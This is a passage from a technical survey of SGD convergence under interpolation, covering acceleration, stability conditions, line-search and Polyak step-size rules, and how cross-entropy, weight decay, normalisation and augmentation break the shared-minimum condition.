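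The PL inequality makes the middle term at least 2αμ · f(w), and interpolation makes the last term at most α²L · L_max · f(w). Each step therefore multiplies the loss by at most 1 − 2αμ + α²L · L_max, which is smallest at α = μ/(L · L_max). Convergence is still exponential, but the step size is now proportional to μ. In the running example, the step size falls from 0.01 to 0.00002 and the number of steps rises from 138,000 to 69 million. Bassily and colleagues left open whether such small steps are necessary.

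Strong growth gives a better result if its constant ρ is moderate. It bounds the last term by ½α²ρL · ‖∇f(w)‖², so the step size α = 1/(ρL) reduces the expected loss by at least ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2ρL). Together with the PL inequality, this gives the rate of Vaswani and colleagues, 1 − μ/(ρL) per step. Without the PL inequality, summing the reductions over k steps shows that the smallest expected squared gradient norm is at most 2ρL · (f(w_0) − f*)/k. Full gradient descent has the same guarantee with ρ = 1. If the best known bound is ρ ≤ L_max/μ, the PL rate is again 1 − μ²/(L · L_max), so strong growth does not improve on the result of Bassily and colleagues.

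The PL inequality guarantees that the loss is steep but does not fix the direction of the slope. Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Aiming towards the minimizers*, add what was missing. Let w̄ be the minimiser nearest to w. Their aiming condition requires, for some θ > 0,

⟨∇f(w), w − w̄⟩ ≥ θ · f(w),

so that a step against the gradient heads at least partly towards w̄. Convex losses satisfy it with θ = 1. The expansion of the squared distance then works as in the convex proof, with w̄ in place of w*:

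E‖w_new − w̄‖² ≤ ‖w − w̄‖² − 2α(θ − αL_max) · f(w).

If the loss also grows at least as fast as ½μ times the squared distance to the nearest minimiser, as the PL inequality implies, then this distance shrinks exponentially for any step size α below θ/L_max, a bound that no longer depends on μ.

| Assumptions besides interpolation | Step size | Steps in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Convex samples, strongly convex full loss | 1/L_max | 138,000 |
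| PL inequality only | μ/(L · L_max) | 69 million |
| PL inequality, strong growth with ρ = 100 | 1/(ρL) | 690,000 |
| Quadratic growth, aiming with θ = 1 | 1/(2L_max) | 550,000 |

The aiming condition suits over-parameterised models because it refers to the nearest minimiser, not to one fixed point. The minimisers of these models often form a curved valley, where the gradient points towards the valley floor but rarely at a particular point on it. Close to the floor, a smooth loss with quadratic growth is approximately quadratic across the valley, so the inner product is about twice the loss. Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues prove that θ can be taken arbitrarily close to 2 in a small enough neighbourhood. For wide networks with a linear output layer, they prove θ = 1 in a ball around the random starting point.

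Like the earlier theorem on tangent kernels, that proof requires extremely wide networks. SGD needs a larger ball than full gradient descent because its iterates may wander. The ball's radius grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the failure probability, and the required width rises steeply with the radius.

Their experiments support the conclusion more than the argument behind it. On MNIST, a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units converged in nearly the same number of steps under mini-batch SGD as under full gradient descent, both with a step size of 0.1. The ranges of step sizes that worked for the two methods differed by a factor of 20, far less than the PL theory implies. When they trained a network with four hidden layers for 1,000 passes, the ratio R from the previous section grew almost linearly throughout, so a rate that requires one fixed ρ for the whole run describes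 such training poorly.

### Does momentum help?

Nesterov's accelerated method computes each gradient at a point slightly beyond the current one, in the direction of the last move. With full gradients and a strongly convex loss, it cuts the number of steps from order L/μ to order √(L/μ), or from 500 to 22 in the running example. Researchers have disputed since 2018 whether mini-batches allow a similar gain under interpolation.

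Vaswani and colleagues prove that under strong growth an accelerated form of SGD needs on the order of ρ√(L/μ) steps. Plain SGD needs L_max/μ, here 10,000. The accelerated bound is better if ρ is below about 450. It gives 2,200 steps at ρ = 100, but 224,000 in the worst case, ρ = L_max/μ. Some ordinary problems are close to this worst case. For Gaussian inputs with many directions of comparable curvature, ρ is about as large as the number of steps that plain SGD needs, so the accelerated bound is larger by a factor of about √(L/μ).

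Liu and Belkin (2018), in *Accelerating SGD with momentum for over-parameterized learning*, proved that Nesterov's method with sampled gradients can fail to accelerate SGD. In their test problem, each input has two features, one on a much larger scale than the other, and a coin flip decides which one is nonzero. For any constant step size and momentum, the method's expected loss eventually falls no faster than that of plain SGD, up to a constant factor in the exponent. With the best step size for SGD and a momentum of 0.6 or more, the method diverges. When the momentum γ is close to 1, the method repeats each move many times, but the largest stable step size shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ, which cancels the gain.

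This does not contradict the theorem of Vaswani and colleagues, even though strong growth holds for that problem with ρ = 6 however different the two scales are, because the two results concern different algorithms. The usual method has two settings, a step size and a momentum. Vaswani and colleagues write the method with an extra sequence of points, whose step size they set ρ times smaller than the usual method implies.

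Liu and Belkin reach the same form in a different way. Their method, MaSS, adds a correction after the extrapolation that undoes part of the last gradient step. On linear models with squared loss, it converges for every step size at which SGD does, and its guarantee is never worse than SGD's. If the curvatures along the two features differ by a factor of 1,000, the theorems for MaSS and for the version of Vaswani and colleagues both give about 190 steps, while plain SGD needs about 6,000. Liu and Belkin also report that MaSS trained convolutional and residual networks better than SGD, the usual Nesterov method and Adam.

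*Faster Convergence of Stochastic Accelerated Gradient Descent under Interpolation* (Mishkin, Pilanci and Schmidt, 2024) claimed that the accelerated method needs √(ρL/μ) steps instead of ρ√(L/μ). At the worst-case ρ, that would reduce the running example from 224,000 steps to 2,200, and the accelerated method would never be slower than SGD. Mishkin and colleagues have since found an error: the proof covers only a scheme that uses the full gradient in one of its sequences, which defeats the purpose of sampling. Using a sampled gradient there brings back the factor ρ, and they say they do not know whether √ρ is achievable.

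The hoped-for rate is not achievable in general, as one of their own examples shows. Let there be n parameters and n examples, and let example i have the loss ½(w_i − y_i)², so that it gives information only about the target for w_i. Then L = μ = 1/n and ρ = n, and the hoped-for rate would need on the order of √n steps. But a method that uses one random example per step cannot correct a parameter before drawing the matching example. With n = 10,000, about 99% of the loss remains after 100 steps. The number of steps has to grow like n, as in the bound of Vaswani and colleagues. A guarantee that depends only on ρ and L/μ therefore cannot replace ρ with √ρ, though better bounds that use other properties of the data remain possible, as MaSS shows. The more recent rate in *Continuized Nesterov Acceleration for Non-Convex Optimization* also has 1/ρ in its exponent.

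### When SGD stays at a shared minimum

SGD stays at a shared minimum if it reaches one exactly. In practice w only comes close, and whether it stays close depends on the curvature of the sample losses and on the step size.

With a single parameter, let a_i be the curvature of sample loss i at the minimum. A step on example i multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − αa_i. Averaging over the examples, the expected squared distance changes by the factor

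(1 − αa)² + α²s²,

where a is the mean of the curvatures and s² their variance. Full gradient descent has only the first term, so it is stable for α below 2/a. For SGD with a batch of one, the spread of the curvatures counts as well, and the limit drops to 2a/(a² + s²). A batch of m independent draws replaces s² with s²/m.

Two shared minima can have the same mean curvature but different stability limits for SGD. Suppose the mean is 1 over 100 examples. At the first minimum, every example has curvature 1, and SGD is stable for step sizes up to 2 at any batch size. At the second, one example has curvature 100 and the others are flat, so s² is 99. Full gradient descent behaves the same way at both. Near the second minimum, SGD with a batch of one and a step size of 0.1 leaves w unchanged until it draws the steep example, which moves w to the opposite side of the minimum and nine times as far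 away. The largest stable step size there is 0.02 for a batch of one, 0.18 for a batch of 10 and about 1 for a batch of 100.

With many parameters, the curvatures become matrices H_i with average H, and the factor becomes the matrix

(I − αH)² + (α²/m) · (average of H_i² − H²).

The expected squared distance shrinks along every eigenvector of this matrix whose eigenvalue is below 1. Directions along the surface of minimisers have no curvature and do not affect stability. Both terms are non-negative, so either one alone can make a minimum unstable, the first when curvature is high and the second when curvature differs too much between examples.

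For linear regression, Ma and colleagues derived a simple condition that is enough for stability:

α < 2m/(L_max + (m − 1)L).

In the example with one steep sample, it gives exactly the three limits above. For batches up to the critical size, their formula already gives a step size at least about half this limit, which also explains why doubling the step size made their kernel models diverge.

In a linear model the curvature is the same at every fit, so the stability limit depends only on the data. In a network the curvature varies along the surface of minimisers, so the step size restricts where SGD can settle. For example, suppose a model predicts w_1 · w_2 · x and is trained on two examples with x² = 0.5 and x² = 1.5, where each target equals x. Every point on the curve w_1 · w_2 = 1 then fits both examples. The average curvature across the curve is w_1² + w_2², which is smallest at (1,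 1) and grows without limit towards the ends. With a step size of 0.5, full gradient descent can settle only where w_1² + w_2² is below 4, which for positive weights means w_1 between 0.52 and 1.93. SGD with a batch of one can settle only where w_1² + w_2² is below 3.2, which means w_1 between 0.59 and 1.69. The fit (1.8, 0.56) is therefore stable for full gradient descent but not for SGD with a batch of one, although every sample gradient is zero there.

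The expected squared distance is a strict test, because a few extreme runs can dominate it. Suppose half the examples at a shared minimum have curvature 1, half have curvature 3, and α is 0.9. Each step on a single example then multiplies the distance by 0.1 or 1.7. The expected squared distance grows by 45% per step, so the minimum fails the test. Yet over a long run both factors occur about equally often, and the distance is typically multiplied by √(0.1 · 1.7) ≈ 0.41 per step. Nearly every run converges, but rare runs that draw the steep examples many times in a row end up far away. In a network, such a run would soon leave the region where these curvatures apply and might settle elsewhere on the loss surface.

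## Step-size rules that assume every batch can be fitted

The step sizes in the last section depend on constants such as L_max, μ and ρ, which nobody knows for a neural network. Two rules avoid these constants by using the loss and gradient of the current batch instead. Both rely on that batch's loss, f_B, as a guide to the full loss, which is justified only if the batches share a minimum.

### Searching for a step that lowers the batch loss

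Line search is a standard tool for full gradient descent. It tries a large step and shortens it until the loss falls by enough. Vaswani, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Painless Stochastic Gradient*, apply it to one mini-batch at a time. Write g for the batch gradient ∇f_B(w). Starting from a maximum step α_max, the search multiplies α by a fixed factor below 1 until

f_B(w − αg) ≤ f_B(w) − c · α · ‖g‖²,

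where c is a constant between 0 and 1. A very small step lowers the batch loss by about α‖g‖², so the test demands at least the fraction c of that drop. If the batch loss has smoothness constant L_B, every step up to 2(1 − c)/L_B passes, so the search always ends. Each trial needs one more evaluation of the batch loss but no new gradient. By starting each search slightly above the last accepted step, Vaswani and colleagues needed only one extra evaluation per update on average.

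The test does not look at the other batches. To see why this can be safe, take convex sample losses and a minimiser w* of the full loss. Convexity turns the usual expansion of the squared distance into

‖w_new − w*‖² ≤ ‖w − w*‖² − 2α(f_B(w) − f_B(w*)) + α²‖g‖².

1. The test limits the last term, because it implies that α‖g‖² ≤ (f_B(w) − f_B(w_new))/c.
2. Under interpolation w* minimises f_B, so f_B(w_new) cannot be lower than f_B(w*). Hence α‖g‖² ≤ (f_B(w) − f_B(w*))/c.
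3. The squared distance therefore changes by at most −α(2 − 1/c)(f_B(w) − f_B(w*)), which is never positive if c ≥ ½.

So a step that lowers the loss on one batch never moves w away from the point that minimises the loss on all of them. Without interpolation, the second line fails because the batch loss can fall below f_B(w*), and the search can then accept a step that moves w away from w*.

For convex losses under interpolation and c = 2/3, Vaswani and colleagues prove that the averaged parameters have an expected excess loss of at most max(3L_max, 2/α_max) · ‖w_0 − w*‖²/k after k steps, which matches the 1/k rate of full gradient descent. Their exponential rate for strongly convex problems is less useful because it requires at least one individual sample loss to be strongly convex, which is rare in models with many parameters. Their theorem for non-convex losses requires strong growth and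 a maximum step below 2/(ρL), so the step size again depends on unknown constants.

One of their experiments tests the condition directly, by trying to recover a fixed 10-by-6 matrix as a product of two matrices from 1,000 examples. When the inner dimension was 4, the product could not equal the target, and every optimiser stalled at a positive loss. With an inner dimension of 10, SGD with line search converged exponentially to machine precision.

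With two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, line search gave the best training loss and test accuracy of the methods compared, including Adam and SGD with the best constant step from a grid. Results hardly changed for c between 0.1 and 0.5, although the 1/k theorem requires c above ½. Line search also did well on a kernel classification task whose classes the model could not separate, so it can still work when there is a modest departure from interpolation.

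### The Polyak step

The inequality for the squared distance also suggests a step size without any search. Its right-hand side is a quadratic in α, and the best α is

α = (f_B(w) − f_B(w*)) / ‖g‖².

Boris Polyak's 1969 step size for the full loss is the current loss minus the minimum loss, divided by the squared gradient norm. The mini-batch version needs f_B(w*), the loss of the current batch at a solution w* that is unknown during training. Under interpolation, f_B(w*) is the lowest value that f_B can take. For squared error and the usual classification losses that value is zero, so the step is the batch loss divided by the squared norm of its gradient. Loizou, Vaswani and colleagues (2020) based their rule on this observation in *Stochastic Polyak Step-size for SGD*. SGD already computes the batch loss and gradient, so the rule adds almost no computation.

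The step follows the tangent of the batch loss down to the point where the tangent reaches zero. For squared error on one linear example, this step is half a Kaczmarz projection. For strongly convex problems, Loizou and colleagues double the step, which gives the full projection in the linear example.

The earlier gradient bound implies that the undoubled step is at least 1/(2L_max). Under interpolation, Loizou and colleagues prove a 1/k rate for convex losses. For strongly convex full losses, the doubled step shrinks the expected squared distance to the minimiser by a factor of 1 − μ/L_max per update. This matches the rate of a constant step of 1/L_max but doesn't require the value of L_max. The high-probability analysis of Galli and colleagues also covers the Polyak step. *New Results on the Polyak Stepsize* (2025) proves that the stochastic Polyak step has the same rates under interpolation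 as the full-gradient version, but the proof assumes a unique minimiser, which excludes most over-parameterised models.

When the model cannot fit every batch, Loizou and colleagues cap the step at some γ. The bound on the expected excess loss for convex losses is then

‖w_0 − w*‖²/(a · k) + 2γΔ/a, with a = min(1/(2L_max), γ).

The second term is proportional to the loss gap Δ and does not decay. Lowering γ does not remove it, because the term equals 2Δ once γ is below 1/(2L_max). The bound is loose there, since the rule has become SGD with a small constant step, and the error of SGD shrinks with the step size.

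### Two targets that one parameter cannot meet

The earlier regression with one parameter and targets 1 and 3, whose full loss is smallest at w = 2, shows where the remaining error comes from. For a drawn target y, the Polyak step is

½(w − y)² / (w − y)² = ½.

The step size is ½ at every w, so each update moves w halfway to the drawn target, which is either 1 or 3. From w = 2 the next value is 1.5 or 2.5, and the one after that is 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 or 2.75. In the long run w is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3. The average excess loss is 1/6, a third of the minimum loss of ½, and more training does not reduce it.

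Line search does no better, even though each step it accepts lowers the loss on the drawn example. Here the test accepts every step size up to 2(1 − c). With c = ½ the largest accepted step size is 1, which moves w to the drawn example's target. The table assumes that the search starts from a large enough step size to find the largest one that passes.

| Rule | Step size | Long-run average excess loss |
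|---|---|---|
| Line search, c = 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Line search, c = ½ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Polyak, minimum taken as zero | ½ | 0.17 |
| Constant step | 0.1 | 0.026 |
| Polyak, true loss at w = 2 | shrinks to 0 | 0 |

The last row uses f_B(w*), the value needed in the derivation, which is ½ for both examples. The step size is (½(w − y)² − ½)/(w − y)², or zero if the numerator is negative. At w = 2 both losses equal ½, so both step sizes are zero and w stays there. Starting from w = 3, drawing the target 3 leaves w unchanged because its loss is below ½. Successive draws of the target 1 move w to 2.25, then 2.025, then about 2.0003.

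Averaging the values of w that the bouncing rule visits would give the best w, 2, only because the two losses are equally steep. If the second loss is three times as steep, the best w is 2.5. The Polyak step size for that loss is then a third as large, but the gradient is three times as large, so w still moves halfway to each target and averages 2. Orabona and D'Orazio (2025), in *New Perspectives on the Polyak Stepsize*, credit Orvieto and colleagues with showing in 2022 that the rule's expected resting point can differ from the minimum. They also prove that the remaining error is real and not a weakness of earlier proofs. In one of their examples, w jumps at random between the minima of two quadratics, and the expected excess loss never falls below 2/3.

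The rule also fails when the batch's minimum loss is higher than the rule assumes. If both examples are in one batch, the loss is ½(w − 2)² + ½, which never falls below ½, but the rule still assumes a minimum of zero. The step size is then ½ + 1/(2(w − 2)²), which grows without limit as w approaches the solution at w = 2. At w = 2.1 the step size is 50.5, and the update moves w to −2.95.

Orabona and D'Orazio prove that for such a quadratic the set of starting points from which the rule converges has probability zero. They conclude that the instability comes from using the wrong minimum value, and that it can occur even with full gradients. Capping the step size helps only if the cap is low enough, which in this example means below 2. Choosing that cap requires knowing the curvature, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

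Bauwens, Krivodub and Zhang (2026) report such spikes in practice in *Stepsize modulation for cross entropy from local quadratic optimization*. The stochastic Polyak step often spikes early in training, when the loss is large and the gradients are small. For most batches, the cross-entropy loss along the step direction curves upwards before it reaches zero, so a step that follows the tangent to zero goes too far. In their ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10, half the Polyak step was close to two curvature-based step-size estimates during the middle of training. They used those estimates only to adjust an ordinary schedule by up to about 8%, which slightly improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and left it unchanged on CIFAR-100.

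### Using the loss at the solution

Gower, Garrigos and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of an Idealized Stochastic Polyak Method*, study the rule in the last row of the table. They call it idealised because it needs the loss of every batch at the solution. This requirement is weaker than interpolation in one respect, because the model doesn't have to be able to fit the data as long as these losses are known.

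With that number, the distance to w* never increases, whichever batches SGD draws. For convex sample losses with smoothness constants up to L_max, the averaged parameters have an expected excess loss of at most

2L_max‖w_0 − w*‖²/k + √(2L_max · Δ) · ‖w_0 − w*‖/√k.

If Δ is zero, the error falls like 1/k. Otherwise it still goes to zero, but like 1/√k. The rule can be used without knowing which case applies. SGD with a constant step can achieve a similar bound, but choosing that step requires L_max, an estimate of the noise and the number of steps in advance.

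In one set of their tests on random quadratics, all the sample losses had the same minimiser, so interpolation held, but their minimum values varied around 0.5. A momentum version of the rule converged as fast as SGD with momentum at its theoretical step size when it was given the correct minimum values. It stalled when it was given zero or one average value for all batches, and the stall was worse with noisier minimum values or smaller batches. The simple rule therefore needs the right minimum values as well as a shared minimiser.

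### A teacher's loss as a stand-in

In knowledge distillation, a small model (the student) learns with the help of a larger pretrained one (the teacher). Gower and colleagues use the teacher's loss on each batch to estimate the student's loss at its solution. Their method uses only this one number from the teacher per batch, whereas most forms of distillation use the teacher's output probabilities.

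They trained small GPT-2 models for a single pass over three text collections of 0.3 to 2.4 million tokens:

- For a collection of Shakespeare's plays and for WikiText-2, the teacher was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters.
- For the Penn Treebank, GPT-2 Large had a loss above 5, so they used the six-billion-parameter GPT-J instead.

Their momentum version reached the lowest loss on all three collections without tuning, both with and without Adam's per-parameter rescaling. The comparison with SGD is convincing because they searched over SGD's learning rate, both constant and with a schedule. For Adam they tried only one constant rate and one schedule, so a better-tuned Adam might have matched their method.

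The teacher's loss is also only an approximation. Gower and colleagues assume that the student's loss will not fall below it. If the student cannot come close to the teacher, the estimate is too low and the steps are too long. If the estimate is too high, the steps are too short and training stops early.

### Other ways to fill in the missing value

Outside distillation, most variants use a lower bound, usually zero, and limit the damage when it is too low. Two variants that Oikonomou and Loizou describe shrink the steps over time:

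- DecSPS divides the Polyak step by √k and never lets it grow. It reaches the exact solution, but its guarantee is 1/√k even under interpolation.
- AdaSPS divides by the square root of all the excess loss that the batches have shown so far. Under interpolation with convex losses this sum stays bounded, so the steps stop shrinking. In the two-target example it grows by about ½ per update, and the steps shrink like 1/√k.

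The capped Polyak step needs a further correction when SGD uses heavy-ball momentum. Oikonomou and Loizou found that, without it, SGD failed to converge on a simple logistic regression when the momentum β was large. Multiplying the step by 1 − β restored convergence.

Other researchers try to estimate the minimum loss. Loizou and colleagues report that L4, a 2018 method that estimates the batch minimum during training, needs up to three extra settings and does not perform robustly. In *Polyak Stepsize*, Abdukhakimov, Pham and colleagues (2025) estimate the minimum of the full loss using auxiliary parameter settings updated during training. They prioritise practical performance over guarantees in their mini-batch version.

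*Taking the Road Less Scheduled with Adaptive Polyak Steps* (Oikonomou, Pun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive recent tests on language models. It combines the Polyak step with schedule-free training, which replaces a learning-rate schedule with a running average of the parameters. One version uses the true loss at the solution, and the other uses a lower bound. The lower-bound version also replaces ‖g‖² in the denominator with a constant M whenever ‖g‖² is below M, so that small gradients can't produce very large steps.

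The table compares the guarantees for convex losses, up to constants. The schedule-free guarantee also requires bounded gradients, and the DecSPS and AdaSPS guarantees require w to stay within a bounded region.

| Rule | Value used for the batch loss at the solution | Error after k steps |
|---|---|---|
| Capped Polyak step (Loizou and colleagues) | lowest batch loss | 1/k + Δ |
| DecSPS | lower bound | 1/√k |
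| AdaSPS | lower bound | 1/k + √(Δ/k) |
| Idealised step (Gower and colleagues) | true value | 1/k + √(Δ/k) |
| Schedule-free with safeguard (Oikonomou and colleagues) | lower bound | 1/√k + typical error of the bound |

Oikonomou and colleagues repeated the distillation experiment with a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 teacher and a 68-million-parameter student, and this time they tuned the learning rate of every baseline. Their method had the best validation loss on the Shakespeare text, but it needed a cap on the step, which they tuned in the same way.

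They also used the lower-bound version to pretrain GPT-2 models of 124 and 335 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. On the smaller model, it matched schedule-free AdamW in training loss and beat both schedule-free and ordinary AdamW in validation loss. One run took about 21 GPU-hours, compared with 220 and 195 for the two baselines' searches over six learning rates, although the searches ran on faster hardware. A language model's loss on fresh web text stays far above zero, so the theorem leaves a large error term here. This experiment is evidence that the Polyak formula can set a good learning rate even when the model does not fit its batches.

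## Losses and training choices that break the condition

The step-size rules in the last section require batches to share a minimum. A model with enough parameters to fit every example may still have no such minimum, because the loss function, regularisation and random changes to the data during training all affect where a batch's gradient vanishes.

### Cross-entropy and weights that grow without bound

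For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy has the sample loss

f_i(w) = log(1 + e^(−z_i)), with z_i = y_i⟨x_i, w⟩.

With logistic loss, a linear classifier with weights w gets example i right if z_i = y_i · wᵀx_i is positive, where the label y_i is 1 or −1. The gradient of the loss on that example is −s_i · y_i · x_i, where s_i = 1/(1 + e^(z_i)). Since s_i is positive for every finite z_i, no example with nonzero x_i has zero gradient at any finite w, however well the model classifies it. If the full loss has a finite minimiser, the gradients of these examples must sum to zero there even though none of them is zero.

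If a vector u separates the classes, so that y_i⟨x_i, u⟩ is positive for every i, then every sample gradient has a component in the direction −u. The gradients therefore cannot cancel, and the full loss has no stationary point. It approaches zero only as the weights grow without bound. All three definitions of interpolation hold, but only because there is no minimiser or stationary point to check. The loss gap Δ, which is zero here, is more informative because it compares infima, which the losses need not attain.

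For one parameter w and a single example with x = 1 and y = +1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−w)). SGD with step size 1 increases w roughly like log k over k steps, so the loss falls like 1/k. Each tenfold reduction in the loss adds about 2.3 to w and takes about ten times as many steps as the previous one.

Nacson, Srebro and Soudry (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that when SGD trains a linear classifier on any separable dataset, the weights diverge for every step size, and the loss goes to zero for every sufficiently small fixed step size. For almost all such datasets, the logistic loss falls like 1/k, and the direction of the weights approaches the separator with the widest margin at the slower rate of 1/log k. Their limit on the step size is proportional to the batch size up to the full dataset, whereas Ma and colleagues' limit for linear regression levels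 off. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a fixed step size, and its training loss went towards zero. Lowering the step size at any point only slowed this down.

The absence of a finite minimum does little harm to SGD with a constant step size. For inputs of length 1, the length of a sample gradient is at most the sample loss. At a loss of 0.0001, the gradient is no longer than 0.0001, while the general smoothness bound would allow 0.007.

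However, the exponential convergence rates no longer hold. The PL inequality requires the squared gradient to shrink no faster than the loss, but here it shrinks like the square of the loss. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Fast Convergence in Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks with Separable Data*, point out that the inequality therefore fails even for linear models. They recover exponential convergence for full gradient descent on some two-layer networks by dividing the step size by the current loss. The Polyak step has a similar effect. For the loss e^(−w), each step increases w by exactly 1, which shrinks the loss by a factor of e.

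Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-Convex Path*, trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and without weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation. Once the training loss was near zero, the norm of the weights kept growing roughly logarithmically. They also prove that the variance of the sample gradients goes to zero, but their proof assumes that the shared minimisers exist and lie in a bounded region. Cross-entropy on separable data violates that assumption, although the variance still goes to zero in the linear case.

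### Label smoothing and random labels

Label smoothing replaces a hard label with a probability slightly below 1. For two classes and a smoothing factor p, the sample loss becomes

(1 − p) · log(1 + e^(−z)) + p · log(1 + e^z).

*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) calculates that this loss has a finite minimum at z = log((1 − p)/p). For p = 0.1, the minimum is at z ≈ 2.2, where the loss is 0.325. With ten classes and the common target of 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others, the lowest loss is 0.50. A model that reaches the minimum on every example has zero gradient on every example, so the examples still share a minimum. A training loss that stays at 0.325 or 0.50 therefore does not show that the condition has failed. However, a Polyak step that assumes a minimum of zero would be too long.

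Smoothing also makes the data harder to fit. With hard labels, each example only needs a large positive z, but with smoothed labels it needs one particular z, so each example again contributes an equation. Suppose a model has one parameter w, and two examples with inputs 1 and 2 both have the label +1. With hard labels, both losses go to zero as w grows. With p = 0.1, the first example needs w = 2.2 and the second needs w = 1.1. The full loss has its minimum near w = 1.43, where the sample gradients are about −0.09 and +0.09. Smoothing therefore removes this small model's shared minimum at infinity, although a model large enough to fit every smoothed label gets a finite shared minimum.

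The result also depends on whether the loss is averaged over label flips before SGD computes the gradient, as in the smoothed loss. If each label is instead flipped with probability p every time SGD draws the example, the average loss and its minimiser are the same, but each gradient comes from one hard label. At the minimum for p = 0.1, the derivative with respect to the output is −0.1 for a correct label and +0.9 for a flipped one. These average to zero over the draws, but their variance is p(1 − p) = 0.09, so SGD keeps moving.

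### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at each step. For plain SGD this is the same as adding the penalty ½λ‖w‖² to every sample loss, which adds λw to every sample gradient.

Consider a model that predicts w·x, with inputs 1 and 2, targets 1 and 2 and λ = 0.5. Without decay, w = 1 fits both examples. With decay, the sample losses are

f_1(w) = ½(w − 1)² + ¼w² and f_2(w) = ½(2w − 2)² + ¼w².

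With weight decay, both prediction errors are still zero at w = 1, but both gradients are +0.5, so w = 1 is no longer a minimum of either loss. The first loss is lowest at w = 0.667 and the second at w = 0.889. Decay moves the second minimum less because the second example has a larger input. The full loss is lowest at w = 0.833, where the sample gradients are +0.25 and −0.25. Weight decay has therefore raised the variance of the sample gradients at the full-loss minimum from 0 to 0.0625, with the same data.

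*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) gives the general formula for such quadratics. If the average loss is ½a(w − c)², constant weight decay λ moves the minimum from c to ac/(a + λ). Here a = 2.5 and c = 1.

With weight decay, every example's gradient can be zero at the same point only if each example's loss without the penalty has gradient −λw there. *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a matrix of rank at most one. The layer's weight matrix would have to be a multiple of that gradient, so its rank would also be at most one, which is a severe restriction for a neural network. *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) proves a related result for two-layer networks, with a rank limit of two, and notes that training cannot bring all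 batch gradients to zero in practice. It also proves a version for batch gradients that are merely small.

In an ordinary network with weight decay, the gradients from the data must therefore stay nonzero. If they vanished, decay would shrink the weights and the predictions would drift away from the targets. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, observed the consequences in ResNet-18 models. With a large step size and weight decay, the training cross-entropy levelled off until they lowered the step size. In 200-epoch runs on the Tiny-ImageNet image dataset, the estimated scale of the gradient noise rose with the product of step size and decay. In a separate experiment on images similar to CIFAR-10, their models reached zero training error despite weight decay, so a classifier can get every training example right and still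 have gradient noise.

Apte proposes multiplying the decay by the current step size divided by its peak value. The decay then shrinks faster than the gradient step as the step size falls. Under the Robbins–Monro conditions, SGD with this rule on a strongly convex loss converges to the minimum of the unpenalised loss, here w = 1. The remedy requires a decreasing step size, because with the constant step size that interpolation is supposed to allow, the ratio is always 1 and the rule is ordinary weight decay.

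### Weight decay combined with normalisation

Many networks rescale a layer's output to a standard size before passing it on. Multiplying the layer's weights v by a positive constant then has no effect on the predictions. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, prove that adding weight decay to such a network can leave it with no stationary point at all. The proof takes two steps:

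1. Since scaling v does not change the data loss, the slope of that loss along v is zero, so its gradient is perpendicular to v.
2. The gradient of the penalty ½λ‖v‖² is λv, which points along v. The perpendicular data gradient cannot cancel it, so the total gradient has length at least λ‖v‖.

This applies to every example and every batch, so no mini-batch gradient can be zero unless v is zero, where the normalised output is undefined. Interpolation for the regularised losses is again vacuous.

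Suppose the network nevertheless fits all its data exactly. Only the decay then acts, so the weights v shrink while the predictions stay the same. With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, both common values for image classifiers, the length of v halves about every 14,000 steps. Each halving quadruples the curvature of the data loss with respect to v, because the same step now turns v through a larger angle. Eventually the curvature exceeds the limit below which SGD is stable, and even a tiny disturbance pushes the network away from the fit.

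In practice the normalisation includes a small constant ε to avoid division by zero. Ahn and colleagues note that stationary points then exist only where the layer's output is about as small as ε, and that the loss has very high curvature there, on the order of 1/ε.

*Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) measured the full gradient during training. The gradient shrank with good optimisers on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT. It hardly shrank for GPT-2 and grew on ImageNet, although the loss kept improving in both cases. Shrinking normalised weights would produce such growth, but the experiment did not separate this cause from others.

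Normalisation without decay is less harmful if it does not depend on the batch. Weight normalisation, for instance, writes a weight vector as g·v/‖v‖ and trains the length g and the direction v separately. It can still represent every weight vector that fits the data, so minimiser interpolation still holds. But *Implicit Regularization and Convergence for Weight Normalization* (Wu, Dobriban and colleagues, 2019) shows that it adds stationary points to linear regression at g = 0. For example, if the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both targets are 1, the model with g = 0 and v = (1, −1) predicts zero for both examples, and the sample gradients with respect to g are −0.71 and +0.71. They cancel in the full gradient, so stationary-point interpolation fails. Wu and colleagues prove that this failure cannot occur at any point with a lower loss than the model that always predicts zero.

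### Augmentation and mixup

Data augmentation replaces each training image with a random variation of it. Under the general form of Mishkin's definitions, the condition must then hold for every possible variation. The usual recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border, cuts out a random square of the original size and mirrors half of the images. With 81 positions and 2 orientations, each image has 162 versions, so the 50,000 photographs give 8.1 million inputs. The versions of one image resemble one another and have the same label, so the shared minimum can still exist if the network has enough capacity.

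Strong augmentation can also create conflicting targets that no model can fit. If training turns handwritten digits upside down half of the time, the same shape may come from an upright 6 or an inverted 9. A crop that misses the animal in a photograph may leave only grass, labelled "dog" in one image and "horse" in another. At best, the sample gradients then cancel in the full gradient instead of each being zero.

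Mixup trains on blends of two examples. It draws a weight t between 0 and 1, and uses the input t·x_i + (1 − t)·x_j with the target t·y_i + (1 − t)·y_j. Whether this creates conflicts depends on the data and the model:

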